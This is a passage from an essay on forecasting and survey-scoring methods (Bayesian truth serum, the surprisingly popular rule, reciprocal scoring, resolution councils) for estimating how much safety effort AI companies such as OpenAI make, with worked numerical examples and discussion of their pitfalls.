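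Suppose the researcher asks staff at OpenAI's competitors whether OpenAI's safety team can block a release. The staff have heard only unreliable rumors, but they know that 40% of them would say yes if the team had this power and 10% would if it didn't. Those who have heard encouraging rumors say yes and are 75% sure. The others say no but still see a one-in-three chance that the team can block a release. The first group predicts that 32.5% of people will say yes (0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10%), and the second predicts 20%.

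If the team does have the power, 40% say yes, and the geometric mean of the predictions is 24.3%. A yes then scores ln(0.40/0.243), or 0.50. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Answer | Score if the team can block a release | Score if it can't | Average score expected by someone who thinks it can | Average score expected by someone who thinks it can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 | −0.74 | 0.19 | −0.33 |
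| No | −0.22 | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Both groups do best by giving their real opinion, including the people who say yes, even though they expect to be in the minority.

The method works only because people treat their own view as evidence about others, the kind of reasoning Dawes defended. The two groups' predictions, 32.5% and 20%, differ in the same direction as in the false consensus experiments. If everyone had the same expectations about others' answers, the same answer would look best to both groups, and one of them would gain by lying. The truth serum therefore depends on projection and can't remove it. Training people to ignore their own opinions when predicting others' would take away their incentive to be honest.

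Prelec's proof also assumes that people give their own views the right weight, but Krueger and Clement's students gave theirs too much. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the Bayesian truth serum works on real people. Weaver and Prelec tested it mainly by asking people which items they recognised. Some of the items didn't exist, which exposed people who exaggerated.

In a larger test, *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012), John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about misconduct. They told some of them that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by the serum. Of those psychologists, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. Hardly anyone has a reason to confess falsely to fraud, so the higher figure is probably closer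 to the truth.

The serum could help in a similar way if staff at AI companies slant their answers out of loyalty to their employer. But an employee who believes that OpenAI's safety team is powerless maximises her expected score by saying so, even if she is wrong.

### The surprisingly popular rule

The same two questions can also be used to choose the group's answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes selecting the answer that is more popular than people predicted. In the example, 40% say that OpenAI's safety team can block a release, but people predicted on average that only 25% would say so (0.4 × 32.5% + 0.6 × 20%). The rule therefore selects yes, although most people said no.

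The rule works because people who can't tell whether the true share is 40% or 10% will predict something in between. If the team has the power, 40% say yes, which is above the average prediction. If it doesn't, 10% say yes, which is below the average prediction of about 21%. Prelec and colleagues prove that when people reason this way, and there are enough of them, the rule selects the answer that the available evidence best supports.

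Their own example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered, so "no" was more popular than predicted. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't help, because the two groups were about equally confident.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. They asked people about state capitals and general knowledge, had dermatologists judge whether skin lesions were malignant, and had professionals and laypeople estimate the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which they also recorded people's confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, though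 the last difference wasn't statistically significant.

The improvement over majority voting was much larger for state capitals (48%) than for general knowledge (14%). On most of the general knowledge questions, people predicted a fairly even split, so the rule had few chances to overturn the majority. Staff at AI companies might also predict even splits if they had no idea what people at other companies thought.

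Too much projection would also be a problem. Suppose each group simply assumes that 70% of people agree with it. If a share *x* says yes, the average prediction for yes is

0.7*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*) = 0.3 + 0.4*x*,

and *x* is larger than this only when it is above 0.5. The rule then always agrees with the majority. In the example, the average prediction would be 46%, and the rule would wrongly select no. So it needs a well-informed minority that knows it is a minority. An Anthropic employee with a friend on OpenAI's safety team might well know this, since she would be aware that most of her colleagues had no such friend.

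Competitors' staff could also manipulate the result. With 100 respondents, if 20 of those who said no predicted that 99% would say yes, instead of 20%, the average prediction would rise to almost 41% and the rule would select no. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by scoring respondents with the truth serum. Each manipulator would then lose about 2 points on her prediction, four times what a yes answer can earn in the example.

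### Reciprocal scoring

A scoring rule for yes-or-no questions is awkward for a quantity such as the share of OpenAI's computing power that goes to safety. Karger and colleagues (2021) proposed a method for scoring forecasts of such quantities in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The researcher recruits two groups of skilled forecasters and keeps them apart. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median and earns more the closer she gets. If the second group's median is 6%, a forecaster in the first group who predicts 5% has a squared error of 1, and one who predicts 12% has a squared error of 36.

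The members of one group can't coordinate with the other group, so each has to work out what a capable person who studied the evidence carefully would conclude. If she expects the members of the other group to do the same, her best estimate of the truth is also a good prediction of their median forecast.

Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would become known. Forecasts made under it were about as accurate as forecasts scored against the real outcomes. The researchers then had experienced forecasters estimate how different policies would affect Covid deaths, where nobody could observe what would have happened under the policies not chosen. The first test is more informative, but forecasters could find public evidence on its questions, and they may not find any on a rival's safety budget.

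Forecasters can also be poor judges of each other. Eight Metaculus users, for example, overestimated how optimistic their own group was about computing power for safety. Reciprocal scoring would have penalised their guesses even if they were more accurate than the group's actual median.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who has written questions about AI for funders, warns in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) that asking people to predict another group's forecast also "adds layers of indirection" and makes a project harder to run. He points out that scoring rules often discourage people from sharing what they know, though scoring forecasters as a team can fix this.

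### When everyone shares the same distrust

If forecasters all distrust the same rival, scoring them against each other might just reward the distrust. Suppose OpenAI gives 10% of its computing power to safety, but nearly all forecasters believe it gives 4%. One of them learns the true figure from a friend. Under reciprocal scoring, she would still do better to withhold it and answer 4%, because answering 10% would give her a squared error of 36.

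If METR had published the figure after working inside OpenAI, she could expect the other group to have read it too, so 10% would be a good answer. Reciprocal scoring therefore gives forecasters a reason to look for public evidence about a rival, but also to ignore what only they know.

It can also go wrong when people are less distrustful than they think their peers are. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when members of a group misjudge what the others privately believe. The Noisy Channel's *Pluralistic Ignorance and Bayesian Truth Serum* (2010) points out that people who bet on each other's opinions may sensibly follow such a misperception, so the result doesn't reflect what they think. If 70% of a panel privately trusted OpenAI's safety team but everyone thought only 30% did, they would all bet on distrust. The surprisingly popular rule would select trust, because the actual 70%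 is higher than the predicted 30%.

The surprisingly popular rule can even correct a distrust that people really hold. Prelec and colleagues found something comparable with artworks. Art professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they tend to guess low when they see an unfamiliar work. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Every vote included the same assumption, so counting votes counted it repeatedly. Under the surprisingly popular rule, only about 25% of the votes were needed to call a work expensive.

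A bad reputation might work the same way. If most people assume that xAI is careless and know that others do too, they will predict very few favourable answers. A modest number of favourable answers from people with real evidence would then be enough to exceed that prediction.

But people have to know how far the distrust has spread. In the example of OpenAI's safety team, suppose a false news story persuades half of those who would have said yes to say no, which leaves 20% saying yes. If everyone realises how influential the story was and the average prediction of that share falls to 15%, the rule still selects yes. If the average prediction stays at 25%, it selects no. Prelec and colleagues accept that the rule can fail when the available evidence is misleading. Many outlets repeated the report about OpenAI's Preparedness team from a single source, and a story that spreads that way could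 make the rule fail if it was wrong.

So the objection is serious for reciprocal scoring, at least where only a few people know the truth, and less serious for the surprisingly popular rule. It hardly affects the truth serum's main purpose, finding out what people think, but it is a good reason not to treat the serum's results as facts about a rival.

A researcher could look for distrust shared across the panel by adding questions that can later be scored about the same rival, such as whether it will publish its next set of safety tests before a release. If the panel was too pessimistic on many of these, she should suspect its other answers too. She couldn't just apply the same correction to those answers, though, because a company may be more careful about practices that outsiders can check.

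### A forecast of opinion mistaken for a probability

Questions about other people's opinions are also easy to misread. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results.

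One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. The report originally stated that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But the question asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened.

These can be very different numbers. Take an expert who thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 20% will choose it otherwise. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, she should expect

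0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

of the panel to choose it. If she answers 23%, she must think the chance of rapid progress is only about 4%. The two numbers are sure to match only if she expects the whole panel to agree and to be right.

Readers raised this in November 2025. A coauthor of the report at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, arguing that the panel's later judgment would settle the question. By early December the institute had revised the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

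The institute still defended the question. It couldn't have scored a direct question about the speed of progress, because people might disagree in 2030 about which scenario had come true. It also thought that asking people about their peers usefully separates a stubborn person's own view from what she expects the group to say. And it said the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings. That seems fair, since most of the other questions were about events, such as whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous math problems) by 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 60% chance.

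However, correcting the report left the forecasters' answers unchanged. The question ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Nobody knows how many others gave a probability instead of a percentage of the panel, so the 23% may combine both kinds of answer.

A panel on safety effort could easily repeat the mistake. If a researcher asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2028 that OpenAI had maintained its safety effort, an answer of 40% could come from someone who trusted OpenAI but expected a cynical panel. She should ask separately how likely OpenAI is to maintain its effort, how likely most of the panel is to say that it did, and what share would say so if it did and if it didn't. She could then score the predictions about the panel in 2028 and still have a direct forecast of OpenAI's effort.

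### Appointing a council to decide

A researcher could appoint a few people to examine the evidence and settle the question, instead of relying on forecasters' opinions of each other. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list Sempere wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses such a "resolution council" for many of its questions. One question is what fraction of researchers at leading developers will work on safety instead of capabilities, which the council would settle with its best estimate. Sempere put this among the questions that might be too difficult to resolve. Next to a question about how many developers monitor their models for deception, he noted that companies might not make their precautions public.

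A diligent council's large advantage over a panel of peers is that it can interview former employees, compare documents and explain its verdict. A forecaster who learned OpenAI's true figure from a friend would have more reason to report it, because the council might learn it too. But she would still be predicting the council's opinion, so if OpenAI gave 10% to safety and she expected the council to conclude 6%, she would do best to answer 6%.

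Councils also take a lot of time. An earlier project, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, planned for at least five members with technical backgrounds, who would settle yes-or-no questions by majority vote. Its organisers expected each member to spend between five and nine hours on a batch of questions, or 25 to 45 hours for a council of five. That time covered only discussing material that someone else had prepared, and investigating a company's spending would take far longer. According to Metaculus' *Question Writing* guide, staff reject any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the work.

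A council would have trouble finding members who are both well informed and impartial. The people who know most about OpenAI's safety spending work there or used to, and many of the other experts work for its competitors. If OpenAI agreed, the council could ask evaluators working inside the company to report only whether the share was above or below a figure such as 10%.

A researcher could reduce the council's work by having it investigate only some of the questions. She might ask for forecasts on 100 questions, draw ten at random after everyone has answered, and pay ten times as much for accuracy on those ten. Forecasters wouldn't know which questions she would draw, so they would have a reason to be accurate on all of them. If each investigation took 40 hours, this would save 3,600 hours. But ten verdicts, though enough to pay people, would be far too few to show whether the forecasters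 leaned towards distrust.
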